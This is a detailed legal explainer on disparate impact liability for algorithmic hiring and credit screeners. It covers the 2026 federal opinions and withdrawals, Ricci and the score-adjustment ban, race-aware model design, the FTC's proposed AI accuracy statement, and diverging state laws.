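Because Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, the EEOC can stop enforcing it but cannot remove it. The Office of Legal Counsel accepts this, but in its June 9 opinion it tries to narrow each step of the three-step test. It argues that courts must read the statute this way to keep it constitutional. If courts agreed, the test would apply very differently to algorithms.

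The biggest change would be to business necessity. The office would ask an employer to show only that a practice is "rational, convenient, or helpful" for a valid business purpose, and it would presume that aptitude tests, SAT scores and high school diploma requirements are job-related. Duke Power lost *Griggs* over a diploma requirement and aptitude tests. The office replies that the company's record carried a serious risk of intentional discrimination, and that later cases require courts to update the framework. But this is the weakest part of the opinion, because the 1991 Act makes the employer "demonstrate" job-relatedness, and a presumption in the employer's favor comes close to the *Wards Cove* rule that Congress overturned.

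At the first step, the statute already requires the plaintiff to show that a particular practice causes the disparity. The office would require specific facts about causation from the first filing. An applicant who knows only that an online system rejected her would struggle to supply them, because the pass rates are in the employer's or vendor's records.

At the third step, the alternative would have to be equally effective and no more costly, and the employer would win if its cost or effectiveness was "reasonably debatable". Both earlier examples would fail, because the insurer's retrained screener had a slightly lower correlation with job performance (0.24 against 0.25) and the lender's alternative model produced 15 more defaults. Only a model with no measurable loss would count. Such models sometimes exist, and the office accepts that refusing one would support an inference of discriminatory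 intent. Some older authority also supports the office's reading. In *Watson* (1988), four justices wrote that an alternative's cost was relevant, and in 1991 Congress told courts to use the law on alternatives as it stood just before *Wards Cove*.

The opinion still allows statistics as evidence of intentional discrimination, including in "pattern or practice" cases, so a very low adverse impact ratio can still help prove disparate treatment. It expresses no view on age discrimination, for which the Supreme Court recognized disparate impact claims in 2005. Two federal appeals courts have since held that employees can bring such claims but job applicants can't. For disability, Congress expressly banned selection criteria that "screen out or tend to screen out" disabled people, and agencies can't repeal that ban.

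*Inclusive Communities* established that plaintiffs can bring disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act. HUD's regulation told courts how to apply the doctrine to housing, so repealing it would leave mortgage applicants with a claim but less guidance on how to prove it.

A Supreme Court ruling could still change what the statutes require, and a recent one lends the administration some support. Congress had amended section 2 of the Voting Rights Act to cover some discriminatory results, but *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026) limited the section to cases where the facts strongly suggest deliberate discrimination. The Office of Legal Counsel applies that approach to Title VII. Title VII's text is much more detailed, since it sets out the steps of a disparate impact case and assigns the burdens of proof. Even so, *Callais* weakens the argument that disparate impact liability is safe because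 Congress endorsed it.

### Credit: what "on the basis of" means

ECOA has no equivalent of the 1991 Act. The statute makes it unlawful to "discriminate against any applicant" on the basis of race, sex and other traits. The Office of Legal Counsel's June 12 opinion, *Whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act Creates Disparate-Impact Liability* (2026), is the government's most complete argument that this language covers only intentional discrimination.

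The argument that ECOA doesn't cover disparate impact starts from ordinary usage. Discriminating against people on the basis of a trait normally means treating them worse because of it, which a lender unaware of the trait can't do. The Supreme Court has found disparate impact liability without an explicit provision for it only in statutes that contain a phrase about results, such as "otherwise adversely affect" in Title VII, and ECOA has no such phrase.

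The FHA's lending section also lacks a phrase about effects, yet *Inclusive Communities* covered it. The office answers that the Court treated that section as an extension of the FHA's main housing provision, which has such a phrase. This is a plausible reading of a decision that said very little about the lending section.

The office also argues that Congress never ratified the doctrine in ECOA. Supporters' ratification argument is much weaker for credit than for housing. When Congress amended the FHA in 1988, every appeals court to rule on the question had accepted disparate impact under that statute. No appeals court had squarely accepted it under ECOA when Congress amended that law in 2010. Three had assumed without deciding that such claims were available, and one of those had hinted that it would reject them. A fourth, the Ninth Circuit, had written that plaintiffs need not show intent,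 but in a case about a different question.

Supporters have better evidence from 1976. The House and Senate committees wrote in their reports on that year's amendments that courts and agencies could look at the effects of a creditor's practices, and they cited *Griggs* as a guide. The office dismisses the reports as later commentary on words that Congress enacted in 1974, but the 1974 law covered only sex and marital status. The 1976 Congress added race, color, religion, national origin and age, so on race, the reports explain a prohibition that the same Congress was creating. However, the current Supreme Court gives committee reports little weight.

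In 2018 the same office told the CFPB informally that it was reasonable to read ECOA as covering disparate impact. The office says it changed its position because courts then deferred to any reasonable agency reading of a statute, while they now look for the best one.

This is also why a lawsuit against the CFPB rule could settle less than it seems to. If a court struck down the rule for a procedural fault, the old wording would return, but judges wouldn't have to follow that either. Several district courts have allowed disparate impact claims under ECOA, but the Supreme Court has never ruled on whether the statute permits them, and as of June 2026 the office knew of no court that had analyzed the question under *Inclusive Communities*. A judge who did so today would probably agree with the government's reading of the text, but that isn't certain, and an applicant in a district with favorable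 precedent could still bring the claim.

The government concedes that a lender discriminates intentionally if it picks a neutral input because it expects the input to track race. Lenders' checks for inputs that stand in for race therefore keep their full legal basis.

### Who can still sue, and until when

Private plaintiffs can still bring disparate impact cases under Title VII and the FHA, whatever the agencies do. Arnall Golden Gregory's *DOJ Concludes Title VII Disparate Impact Liability Is Unconstitutional* tells employers the same and advises them to keep documenting business necessity.

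| Law | Disparate impact claim? | Private deadline | Federal enforcers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title VII (jobs) | Yes, in the statute | Charge to the EEOC within 180 days, or 300 in most states; lawsuit within 90 days of the EEOC's notice | EEOC; Justice Department for state and local government employers |
| FHA (housing and mortgages) | Yes, under *Inclusive Communities* | Two years to sue; one year to complain to HUD | HUD; Justice Department |
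| ECOA (all credit) | Disputed | Five years | CFPB, FTC, bank regulators; Justice Department |
| Title VI (federally funded programs) | Not for private plaintiffs | None | The agency that provides the funds |

The Title VII deadline is short for someone who may not know that software rejected them. In *Lewis v. City of Chicago* (2010), a case about a firefighters' test, the Supreme Court eased this problem by allowing a new claim each time an employer applies a practice with a disparate impact. A company that keeps using the same screener can therefore still face claims after the deadline for challenging its first use has passed.

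Money is a bigger obstacle for plaintiffs than time. A Title VII plaintiff who proves disparate impact can win back pay, a court order and legal fees, but not the compensatory or punitive damages available for intentional discrimination. Few lawyers would take such a case for one rejected applicant, so these cases mostly make sense as class actions. Algorithms may help plaintiffs bring them. In 2011 the Supreme Court rejected a class action by Walmart's female employees largely because thousands of managers had made separate decisions about them. A single model that scores every applicant the same way is much better suited to a class action.

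A later administration could reverse most of the withdrawals, some faster than others. A president can revoke an executive order immediately. The FTC statement expressly does not bind the commission, so a new majority could vote to drop it, and the Justice Department can withdraw its opinions. Restoring the old Regulation B would take a new rulemaking, and courts would still decide what ECOA means.

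It is less clear how far a later administration could punish what companies are doing now. ECOA's five-year limit would let regulators who took office in January 2029 examine loans made since early 2024. But ECOA also protects lenders that act in good faith in conformity with an official CFPB rule, even if the bureau later rescinds the rule or a court strikes it down. Lenders will argue that the 2026 rule covers them from its effective date, July 21, 2026. A court might decide that declining to test a model doesn't count as conforming to the rule, but lenders would have a serious defense for loans made since that date and a weaker one for older loans.

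Employers are in roughly the opposite position. They have no equally clear federal rule, because the EEOC is withdrawing guidance and has not issued a rule declaring disparate impact lawful. The EEOC has no fixed deadline for suing, but it can act only on a charge that someone filed in time. If nobody files a charge about a screening tool that an employer used in 2026 and then retired, a new EEOC chair in 2029 could do little about it. State enforcers have their own laws, though Executive Order 14365 directs the federal government to challenge some state AI laws.

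### The case against the doctrine

The central objection to disparate impact liability is that fear of it makes employers take race into account. The standard example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven gave firefighters a promotion exam, white candidates did better than others, and the city threw out the results because it feared a disparate impact suit. The Supreme Court ruled against the city because it had no strong basis for expecting to lose such a suit. The Office of Legal Counsel argues that the case still shows this pressure, since the city discriminated to avoid a liability it probably didn't face.

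The constitutional objection follows from this. The government may not discriminate by race without an exceptionally strong justification, and it may not make private companies do so on its behalf. Critics argue that if companies can reliably protect themselves from lawsuits only by balancing their numbers by race, the law in effect requires racial balancing. Justice Scalia wrote in *Ricci* that "the war between disparate impact and equal protection" would come sooner or later. Some of the doctrine's critics expect it very soon (for example, The Volokh Conspiracy, *Office of Legal Counsel Concludes That Disparate Impact Liability Under Title VII*, 2026).

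The pressure that disparate impact doctrine puts on employers depends on how often they can justify a disparity. Almost every job requirement has some disparate impact. The FTC quotes the law professor Gail Heriot, who has offered $10,000 to the favorite charity of anyone who can name a job qualification, from a real case, that affects every group equally, and says she has never had to pay. If nearly every requirement has a disparate impact, its legality depends on business necessity, which critics consider too hard to prove. The Office of Legal Counsel counts 34 "essential" items of documentation for a criterion-related validity study under the Uniform Guidelines. A small employer whose sample is too small for such a study may find it easier to adjust its selection rates.

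Critics also argue that a disparity often reflects causes outside the company, such as unequal schooling, and that calling it discrimination is a serious accusation against people who intended no harm. The FTC adds that agencies have often estimated race from names and addresses, so they infer both the disparity and the discrimination. Errors in these estimates give that complaint some force in credit, but it doesn't apply to hiring data in which applicants report their own race.

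There is limited evidence that disparate impact liability pushes employers toward quotas. *Ricci* involved one city's decision. Vendors do retrain models until the ratio reaches the threshold, which supports the critics. But more than half of the New York City audits published between July 2023 and November 2024, before the federal retreat began, contained at least one ratio below 0.8. Employers who felt compelled to balance their numbers would probably not have posted those results. Another constitutional complaint, that the doctrine excludes white or male plaintiffs, now seems close to settled. The Office of Legal Counsel itself concludes that the doctrine protects majority groups equally, relying on *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), in which the Supreme Court rejected a heavier burden for majority plaintiffs in intentional discrimination cases.

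### The case for the doctrine

Supporters of disparate impact liability first make a democratic argument. They say an administration that dislikes the result should ask Congress to change it, since Congress put disparate impact into Title VII in 1991 and left the FHA's wording alone in 1988. The lawyers de Kervor and Levine describe the two June opinions as an attempt "to reverse hard-won progress from the Civil Rights Movement". The democratic argument is strong against agencies that decline to enforce a statute, but it can't answer a constitutional objection, because Congress can't authorize what the Constitution forbids.

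The second argument is that the doctrine catches intentional discrimination that nobody can prove. In *Inclusive Communities*, the Court wrote that disparate impact liability lets plaintiffs counteract "unconscious prejudices and disguised animus". Duke Power is again the best example, because the trial court found no discriminatory purpose even though the new test requirement began on the day Title VII took effect. The FTC replies that judges are experienced at detecting pretext, but if the Duke Power requirement was a pretext, the trial court missed it.

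The Office of Legal Counsel would make this second purpose, exposing hidden intent, the doctrine's only one. That would remove most of the doctrine's use for algorithms. A manager may adopt a test to hide a motive, but a model trained on past records usually doesn't conceal anyone's intent, and its buyers may not know that it disadvantages anyone. Under that reading, a badly built screener that accidentally rejects qualified Black applicants is lawful as long as it has some plausible connection to the job.

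This is why the third argument, about needless barriers, matters most here. In *Griggs*, the Supreme Court wrote of removing "artificial, arbitrary, and unnecessary barriers to employment". The National Women's Law Center's *The Office of Legal Counsel's Opinion on the "Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability"* (2026) gives examples such as unnecessary degree requirements, credit checks, limits on how far an applicant may live from work, and AI résumé reviews. A rule that excludes more of one group than another and does nothing for the employer harms people for no benefit, regardless of intent.

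Both sides agree that purely arbitrary barriers should go, but they disagree about who has to produce the evidence. Suppose a retailer's screener marks down applicants who live more than ten miles from the store because its designers think long commutes make people quit. Where neighborhoods are segregated, that may exclude many more Black than white applicants. Under the Office of Legal Counsel's reading, the rule stands because the theory about commutes is plausible, unless the applicant can prove that an alternative would work just as well at no extra cost. Under the test as courts have generally applied it, the retailer, which has staff records the applicant lacks, would have to show that people with long commutes leave sooner.

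## Whether correcting a disparity is itself discrimination

Title VII bans disparate treatment as well as disparate impact, so an employer that finds a gap between groups can break the law in closing that gap. The hospital's screener in the earlier table selected 120 of 400 applicants from group A (30%) and 42 of 200 from group B (21%). If group A is white and group B is Black, the hospital could raise the ratio of selection rates from 0.70 to above 0.8 by giving five white applicants' places to Black applicants. Those five white applicants would have a strong case that the hospital had intentionally discriminated against them.

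### What New Haven did wrong

The leading case is *Ricci v. DeStefano*, in which New Haven discarded the results of its firefighters' promotion exams. In late 2003, the city tested 118 candidates for captain or lieutenant. On the captain exam, 64% of white candidates passed, compared with 37.5% of Black candidates, a ratio of 0.59. City rules limited promotions to the top scorers, and no Black candidate ranked high enough for the posts then vacant.

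The city's Civil Service Board held five meetings on whether to certify the results (Supreme Court, 2009). The evidence against the exams was thin. The company that wrote them had interviewed serving officers, ridden along with them and taken every question from approved sources. The city relied most on the testimony of Christopher Hornick, who ran a competing firm and had not studied the test in detail. He suggested that an assessment center, where candidates act out real situations, might work better. But he also called the exams "reasonably good" and said the board's best option might be to certify the results. The board split two to two, so it did not certify them. Eighteen firefighters who had passed, seventeen white and one Hispanic, sued the city.

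The trial court saw no discrimination, since everyone had taken the same test and the city had promoted nobody. The Supreme Court disagreed, five to four, holding that the city had rejected the results because of the race of the people who did well, and that this was disparate treatment unless the city had a defense. The Court accepted one defense, that an employer may act on race if it has a "strong basis in evidence" for believing that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact.

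A low ratio alone doesn't provide a strong basis in evidence, because an employer with a low ratio is liable only if its test isn't job-related or if it refuses an equally valid alternative with less impact. New Haven had little evidence of either. A legal column on FindLaw points out that nothing in Title VII's text requires a strong basis in evidence. Justice Ginsburg, dissenting, would have required only good cause to think the exams were indefensible.

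A report containing only ratios, such as a Local Law 144 audit, therefore can't justify a race-based fix. The hospital would need a validity study showing that its screener doesn't predict performance, or a tested alternative that works equally well.

The Supreme Court also said that if the city certified the results and Black firefighters sued, the city could defend itself with strong evidence that discarding the results would have been disparate treatment. That defense proved weaker than it sounded, because in 2011 a federal appeals court let a Black firefighter pursue a disparate impact claim over the same exams.

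*Ricci* leaves employers free to consider how a test will affect different groups while designing it, before anyone takes it. This distinction is harder to apply to software, because a screener's next version is a new design for future applicants but may also be a reaction to the results of past ones.

### The ban on adjusting scores

Since 1991, Title VII has explicitly barred employers from changing applicants' test results, or setting "different cutoff scores" for them, because of race, color, religion, sex or national origin, even to correct a disparity (U.S. Code, *Unlawful employment practices*, 1995).

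Congress was reacting to public employment offices' practice of giving jobseekers a federal aptitude test and reporting each person's rank within their own racial group. A Black and a white applicant with the same reported score could have quite different raw scores. A committee of the National Academies had recommended that score adjustments continue in some form.

Psychologists have offered several reasons for adjusting scores. Portland State University's course outline *Personnel Selection, Placement, and Classification* lists social goals and technical correction, since a test may predict performance differently in different groups. The statute makes no exception for technical correction. In the earlier insurance example, where a Black adjuster's score of 55 might mean the same as a white adjuster's 65, a lower cut-off for Black applicants would make the screener more accurate but would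 still be illegal. The insurer would have to repair the screener or stop using it.

Courts have sometimes allowed different physical test standards for men and women. In *Bauer v. Lynch* (2016), an appeals court held that the FBI could require 30 push-ups of male trainees and 14 of female trainees if the burden on each was equal. The court relied on physiological differences between the sexes, a reason that doesn't extend to race or to résumé scores.

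### What the 2023 admissions ruling adds

In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Supreme Court held that Harvard and the University of North Carolina could not consider applicants' race in the way they did. The ruling interpreted the Equal Protection Clause and Title VI, which covers recipients of federal funds. It did not interpret Title VII, under which employers already had very little room to favor an applicant because of race. The main exception was for voluntary affirmative action plans, which the Court allowed within limits in 1979 and 1987, but those precedents now look vulnerable.

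The ruling doesn't forbid measuring outcomes by race, or choosing neutral criteria with their racial effects in mind. In 2024 the Court declined to hear a challenge to a selective Virginia high school that had dropped its admissions tests partly to diversify its intake, although two justices wanted to take the case. But the 2023 opinion warned universities that "what cannot be done directly cannot be done indirectly". Opponents of race-aware modeling will probably use that line against developers who use race in training a model but don't give the finished model access to it.

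### Five ways to respond to the same gap

The hospital has at least five options. They differ in what they use race for and when.

| Response | Information about race | When the hospital uses it | Risk of a claim by white applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate cut-off for Black applicants | Each applicant's race | At the decision | Very high |
| Drop an input for everyone | Pass rates by group | Between hiring rounds | Low |
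| Choose among near-equal models | Each model's pass rates by group | After training, before use | Fairly low, but untested |
| Penalize disparity in training | Race of each person in the training data | During training | Uncertain, and the most disputed |
| Do nothing | Pass rates by group | Never, beyond the audit | None |

Suppose the cut-off is 70 and scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. Lowering the cut-off to about 67 for Black applicants would raise their selection rate to about 30%. But two people who both scored 68 would then get different results because of their race, which is what the 1991 ban describes. The statute doesn't define "employment related tests", so lawyers could argue about whether a résumé score is one. Even if the hospital showed that it isn't, a separate cut-off would still be ordinary disparate treatment.

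Dropping an input is much safer. If the screener marks applicants down for employment gaps, and the hospital finds that these gaps don't predict job performance, it can remove that input for everyone. This is roughly what *Griggs* required of Duke Power. After *Ricci*, a federal appeals court rejected a white police officer's claim against Buffalo, which had replaced an old promotion test with a new one (*Maraschiello v. City of Buffalo Police Department*, 2013). The hospital's risk would rise if it rescored past applicants and withdrew offers.

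In the third option, the hospital trains many versions of the screener, as some lenders do when they search for alternatives. Suppose one version is about as accurate as the current one and selects 112 white applicants (28%) and 50 Black applicants (25%), a ratio of 0.89. No score depends on anyone's race, but the hospital picks this version because of its racial results.

The closest precedent is *Hayden v. County of Nassau* (1999). The county gave a 25-section police entrance exam, then scored only nine sections, a combination that kept the exam valid and reduced its adverse impact. An appeals court upheld this because the county graded everyone the same way. *Ricci* casts some doubt on the decision, since Nassau chose the sections after candidates had taken the exam. A hospital that chooses its model before people apply is in a better legal position.

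The fourth option builds the goal into training. A model normally learns by minimizing its prediction errors. The developer adds a second term:

quantity to minimize = prediction error + λ × (gap between the groups' average scores)

With λ at zero, this is an ordinary model. Raising λ narrows the gap but allows more errors. The finished screener doesn't use an applicant's race as an input, but the race of everyone in the training data has influenced its weights. Title VII makes a practice unlawful if race was "a motivating factor" for it, even alongside other factors, and a white applicant would cite λ as proof.

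*Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* (2018), by Zachary Lipton, Julian McAuley and Alexandra Chouldechova, identifies a further problem. When other inputs correlate with race, a penalized model can treat the groups differently through those inputs. It might reward living in a mostly Black neighborhood, even though that has nothing to do with hospital work. This would help white applicants who live there and hurt Black applicants who live elsewhere. They argue that openly treating the groups differently would be better, but Title VII prohibits that in hiring.

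The legal difference between the third and fourth options may be smaller than it looks, because a developer who trains 10,000 models and keeps the one with the smallest gap is also optimizing with race data, only less efficiently.

If the hospital does nothing, white applicants have no complaint, but Black applicants can sue. The gap is statistically significant and the ratio is below 0.8, so the hospital would probably have to prove that the screener is job-related. If it can, and no comparable alternative exists, keeping the screener is lawful. Knowing about the gap isn't in itself intentional discrimination. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), a case about veterans' preferences, the Supreme Court held that intent means choosing a policy "because of," not merely "in spite of," its effect on a group.

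### The dispute over race-aware models

The critics' best argument also rests on the "because of" test. Suppose a developer had two equally accurate screeners and picked one because it selected fewer Black applicants. Almost everyone would call that disparate treatment, even though race was not an input to the screener. Critics say the same must hold when the developer picks a screener because it selects more Black applicants, which usually means fewer white ones. The Office of Legal Counsel's view that a lender discriminates if it picks a neutral input in order to track race would also apply in both directions.

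Some scholars who favor fairness methods also worry that the methods may be unlawful. In *Affirmative Algorithms* (2020), Daniel Ho and Alice Xiang expected courts to treat many of them as "algorithmic affirmative action". They looked for a safer legal basis in government contracting cases, which allow race-based remedies for an institution's own past discrimination.

The FTC goes much further than the scholars. When it announced its withdrawal from disparate impact in August 2026, it called "race-based analysis of outcomes" pernicious, which would seem to condemn auditing for disparities as well as correcting them. That position is hard to reconcile with the government's continued use of statistics to prove intentional discrimination.

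Pauline Kim makes the best case that correcting a disparity need not be discrimination in *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022). She rejects the common starting assumption that any use of race in building a model discriminates against white people and needs a special justification. Someone chose which years of data the original model would use, which outcome it would predict and which inputs it would include. Other reasonable choices would have selected different applicants, so the original model isn't a neutral baseline and no applicant is entitled to its results. On this view, a developer can check whether a choice puts Black applicants at an unjustified disadvantage, and then make a different choice, without taking away anything other applicants were entitled to.

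Kim's argument works well for dropping a useless input and reasonably well for choosing among models that perform about equally well. It is weaker when a developer uses a heavy penalty, raising λ even after the unjustified barriers are gone.

Defenders also answer the critics' symmetry argument by pointing to the third step of Title VII's disparate impact test. That step makes employers liable for refusing an alternative with a smaller disparity, and nobody can find one without comparing results by race. If the comparison were itself disparate treatment, Title VII would prohibit what it also requires. A developer who picks a screener to widen a gap has no such justification in the statute. This seems to be the stronger reading of Title VII as it stands, but it depends on disparate impact staying in the statute.

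### How the justification disappears

The *Ricci* defense also depends on disparate impact liability. If the Supreme Court struck down that liability or Congress repealed it, no employer could have a strong basis for expecting to be liable, and a race-based fix would lose the only defense *Ricci* provides.

A credit card lender that adopts a less discriminatory model can no longer cite the federal credit rules as its reason, though a mortgage lender can still cite the Fair Housing Act. Under the EEOC's affirmative action guidelines, which it rescinded in July 2026, employers could act on an analysis showing actual or potential adverse impact, and those that relied on the guidelines in good faith had a defense.

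Race-neutral fixes would stay lawful without disparate impact liability. The hospital could still drop an input because it doesn't predict performance. But its files would show that its search for such inputs began with an audit by race, and a white applicant's lawyer would ask to see them. Companies would therefore have a reason to describe every change as an improvement in validity, or to avoid the audit.

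Executive Order 14281 says that disparate impact liability "all but requires" employers to engage in racial balancing. The law firm Potomac Law replies that *Ricci* forbids such balancing unless the employer has strong evidence that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. This reply is right about open balancing like New Haven's, but less convincing about vendors who retrain a model until its impact ratio passes.

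### The FTC's proposed statement on accuracy

In July 2026 the FTC proposed a different objection, that such fixes may deceive customers. Its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) appeared in the Federal Register on July 7, after a 2–0 vote. Executive Order 14365 had told the agency to explain when its ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that require changes to AI models' "truthful outputs".

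The FTC treats conduct as deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to them. The proposal applies that test as follows:

- AI companies have told consumers, explicitly or implicitly, that their systems give the best answers that technology and resources allow. PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026) reports that the statement quotes marketing by Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI.
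- Consumers therefore expect accuracy. The statement cites a figure that over 90% of users don't check the answers they get.
- A company that deliberately steers its system toward some other goal, without saying so, probably deceives them. The FTC's example is a model that its developer has trained to correct "historical injustices" in the facts.
- The motive doesn't matter, so complying with a state law is no excuse. Ordinary mistakes, including invented facts (hallucinations), don't count as steering.

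The statement is mostly about chatbots, but it could reach hiring and lending tools. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) interprets the FTC's concern as extending to developers who alter outputs to reduce disparate impact in employment or lending. The law firm also expects risk for companies that adapt and deploy other firms' models. Steptoe, another law firm, thinks the statement may matter particularly to financial companies that use AI in underwriting. A vendor would be an obvious target if it penalized disparity in training and then sold its screener as the most accurate available.

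The company can avoid the problem by disclosing what it did. The notice would have to make clear that the system puts other goals ahead of what users would expect, and be prominent and persistent, so a line in the terms of service wouldn't be enough. Arnold & Porter asks whether a statement that outputs comply with antidiscrimination law would be enough, which the proposal leaves unclear. Business customers are easier to inform than the public, and many hiring vendors already advertise that they test for bias. A vendor could state in its contract and product documentation that it chose a model with an AUC of 0.777 over one with 0.780 to reduce a disparity.

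This disclosure route weakens the FTC's claim about state law. The FTC Act doesn't expressly preempt (override) state law, so the agency relies on a conflict between the two. Moriarty (2026), in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*, explains that this is difficult because a company can comply with both by obeying a state law such as Colorado's and telling its customers that it does so. The agency is left to argue that state law is an obstacle to Congress's purposes, a theory that the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, called "an incoherent doctrine" when he was Virginia's solicitor general. Moriarty, who advised the previous FTC chair, concludes that the FTC's statement backs away from any strong preemption claim.

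The agency took comments until July 31 and does not appear to have issued a final version by early December. Even a final statement would not be legally binding by itself. BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026) describes policy statements as normally the least binding form of agency guidance. The final statement's effect would come from investigations or the fear of them.

### Objections to the accuracy statement

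The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and advocacy group, argues that obeying a state consumer protection law isn't deceptive and that breaking one is more likely to be deceptive. EPIC (2026) also says the FTC can't use a policy statement to do what Congress has declined to do. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a bill.

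In a joint comment, the digital rights groups Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026) argue that developers' decisions about what a model says are protected speech, and that the government can't make itself the judge of which answers are accurate. They add that there is no unaltered model to return to, because developers make choices at every stage. In their view, accuracy is a clear concept for a system that diagnoses disease from labeled data, less clear for one that judges job applications, and incoherent for a chatbot as a whole.

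The free speech objection is strong for chatbots but doesn't help much with screeners. The American Civil Liberties Union, which also opposes the statement, makes the same distinction, saying that using a model to decide who gets a job or a loan is conduct, which governments may regulate (ACLU, 2026). It adds that consumers may reasonably expect AI tools to obey discrimination law, which seems a serious problem for the FTC's theory. Federal law already bars a screener from using race even where race would improve its predictions, and nobody thinks a vendor deceives an employer by leaving it out.

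The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2026) notes that the FTC cites no case in which a company misled a consumer by trying to comply with civil rights law, and expects the FTC's statement to discourage companies from complying. The FTC's concern has some merit, though, because a lender that pays for the best available predictions and unknowingly gets slightly worse ones has a fair complaint, even if nobody has made it yet.

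### Does a smaller gap make a prediction less true?

The FTC's theory assumes that reducing a disparity moves a model away from the right answer. Whether it does depends on what the model predicts and how good the alternatives are.

Suppose the hospital could try out all 600 applicants, and that 30% of each group would do the job well, which is 120 of the 400 white applicants and 60 of the 200 Black applicants. Its managers recognize every good white worker but rate 18 of the 60 good Black workers as poor, so they record 120 good white workers and 42 good Black workers. A screener that reproduces these ratings perfectly selects 30% of white applicants and 21% of Black applicants, the same rates that the audit found.

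A screener that selects all 180 good workers makes 18 mistakes when measured against the ratings, so its accuracy is 97%, compared with 100% for the first screener. Measured against actual performance, its accuracy is 100%, compared with 97% for the first. By the hospital's own test, closing the gap would appear to make the screener worse. This problem is called label bias because the errors are in the outcomes, or labels, that the model learns to predict.

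But the same ratings could be fair. If only 42 of the 200 Black applicants would do well, a screener that selected 60 would take on at least 18 people who would struggle. The hospital can't tell from the ratings alone whether they are fair. It would need other evidence, such as error rates or attendance, or a check on whether managers rate the same work differently.

The ACLU's comment describes a LinkedIn recommendation algorithm that learned to promote men over women because men looked for jobs more aggressively, which didn't make them better qualified. Correcting that would have made the recommendations more useful to employers. Label bias is less of a worry in lending, where whether a borrower defaults doesn't depend on a manager's opinion.

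Near-equal models pose a different problem for the FTC. If two screeners each get 510 of 600 applicants right but make their mistakes about different people, neither is more truthful than the other, so choosing the one with the smaller disparity does not suppress a more truthful one. The NCLC's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* goes further and says that the FTC's view contradicts more than a decade of work on evaluating AI systems.

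Some fixes do reduce accuracy. The lender's alternative model in the earlier example produced 15 more expected defaults, and a large enough fairness penalty will make any model less accurate. A company can find out whether its fix reduces accuracy by testing the original and corrected models on fresh data, provided the labels are sound. If accuracy falls, the test shows how much customers are giving up. If it doesn't, the FTC has no grounds to object that the company suppressed accuracy, although a white applicant could still argue that the company chose the model because of race.

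## State laws that now diverge

States can enforce their own discrimination laws even if federal agencies stop enforcing disparate impact law. Those laws now differ in what an auditor's evidence has to prove. In California, New Jersey and Illinois, a hiring tool can be unlawful because of its results. Colorado's new act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, mainly requires companies to tell people about a tool and let them contest its decisions. Texas's AI act bans only intentional discrimination.

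Unlike New York City, none of these five states requires employers to run a bias audit. Their laws affect auditing indirectly, by attaching consequences to whether a company has run one.

### States that look at results

California's Fair Employment and Housing Act already allowed disparate impact claims. The state's Civil Rights Council applied the act's regulations to software in rules that took effect on October 1, 2025. The rules cover any computational process that makes an employment decision or helps a person make one. They therefore cover a résumé score even if recruiters read every résumé, whereas New York City's law would often exclude it.

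California's disparate impact test resembles Title VII's. Once an applicant shows that a tool has an adverse impact, the employer must prove that the tool serves an overriding legitimate business purpose, that the business needs it to run safely and efficiently, and that it achieves its purpose. The applicant can still win by showing that an alternative would work equally well with less adverse impact. The state's rules on employee selection also adopt the Uniform Guidelines, citing the 1978 text, so the Guidelines' validation standards should survive in California even if the EEOC repeals them.

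California doesn't require employers to test for bias, but evidence of testing, or the lack of it, is relevant to both the claim and the defense. Courts can consider the testing's quality, recency and scope, its results, and what the employer did about them. This partly counters the advice that a record of a rejected better model would help a plaintiff, because in California having no record can help the plaintiff too. An employer that tests and fixes what it finds should do best, while one that finds a ratio of 0.70 and ignores it may do worst. The rules let the court decide how much weight to give the evidence, and testing is not a complete defense.

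Employers must also keep applications, selection criteria and the tool's data for four years. The tool's data includes applicants' inputs and scores, and any data used to customize the tool for that employer. The general federal minimum for hiring records is one year. This may be the most useful part of the rules for auditors, because they need the scores to calculate a ratio.

New Jersey's Division on Civil Rights adopted disparate impact rules covering employment, lending and housing in December 2025, under the state's Law Against Discrimination. An employer or lender must show that a practice with a disparate impact is necessary to achieve a "substantial, legitimate, nondiscriminatory interest". A job applicant can then win by proving that a less discriminatory alternative would be equally effective. The state had issued guidance in January 2025 clarifying that a company can be liable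 for a tool that a vendor built, even if the company doesn't understand how it works.

New Jersey has no safe harbor for companies that test their automated tools and no special recordkeeping rule for those tools, so an audit is ordinary evidence. The state's rules matter most for lenders, because Regulation B no longer contains the federal effects test but card and car lenders in New Jersey still face a written state test.

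Illinois House Bill 3773, in force since January 1, 2026, amended the Illinois Human Rights Act to regulate employers' use of AI in recruitment, hiring, promotion and other employment decisions. Employers may not use AI that "has the effect of" subjecting employees to discrimination in these decisions, or use zip codes as a proxy for protected groups. They must also notify employees that they use AI for these purposes. The law leaves the details of that notice to the state's Department of Human Rights.

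The amendment doesn't mention business necessity, alternatives, testing or records. Read literally, it would prohibit even a well-validated screener that produces any disparity. Illinois courts will more likely apply Title VII's three steps, since they often follow federal reasoning in Human Rights Act cases. The ban on zip codes is easier to audit, because the auditor can start with the list of inputs. It is less clear how the ban applies to a screener that uses commuting distance, like the retailer's in the earlier example.

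### Massachusetts and Earnest

States can also act against lenders under general consumer protection laws. In July 2025, Massachusetts Attorney General Andrea Joy Campbell announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest Operations, a student lender. One of the disputed inputs in its evaluation of applicants was their college's cohort default rate, the share of former students who default on federal loans within about three years of starting repayment. The attorney general alleged that using this rate led to worse approval rates and loan terms for Black and Hispanic applicants.

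The attorney general also alleged that Earnest had not tested its models for disparate impact, had trained them on arbitrary human decisions, had automatically rejected some applicants because of their immigration status, and had given some applicants inaccurate reasons for rejecting them.

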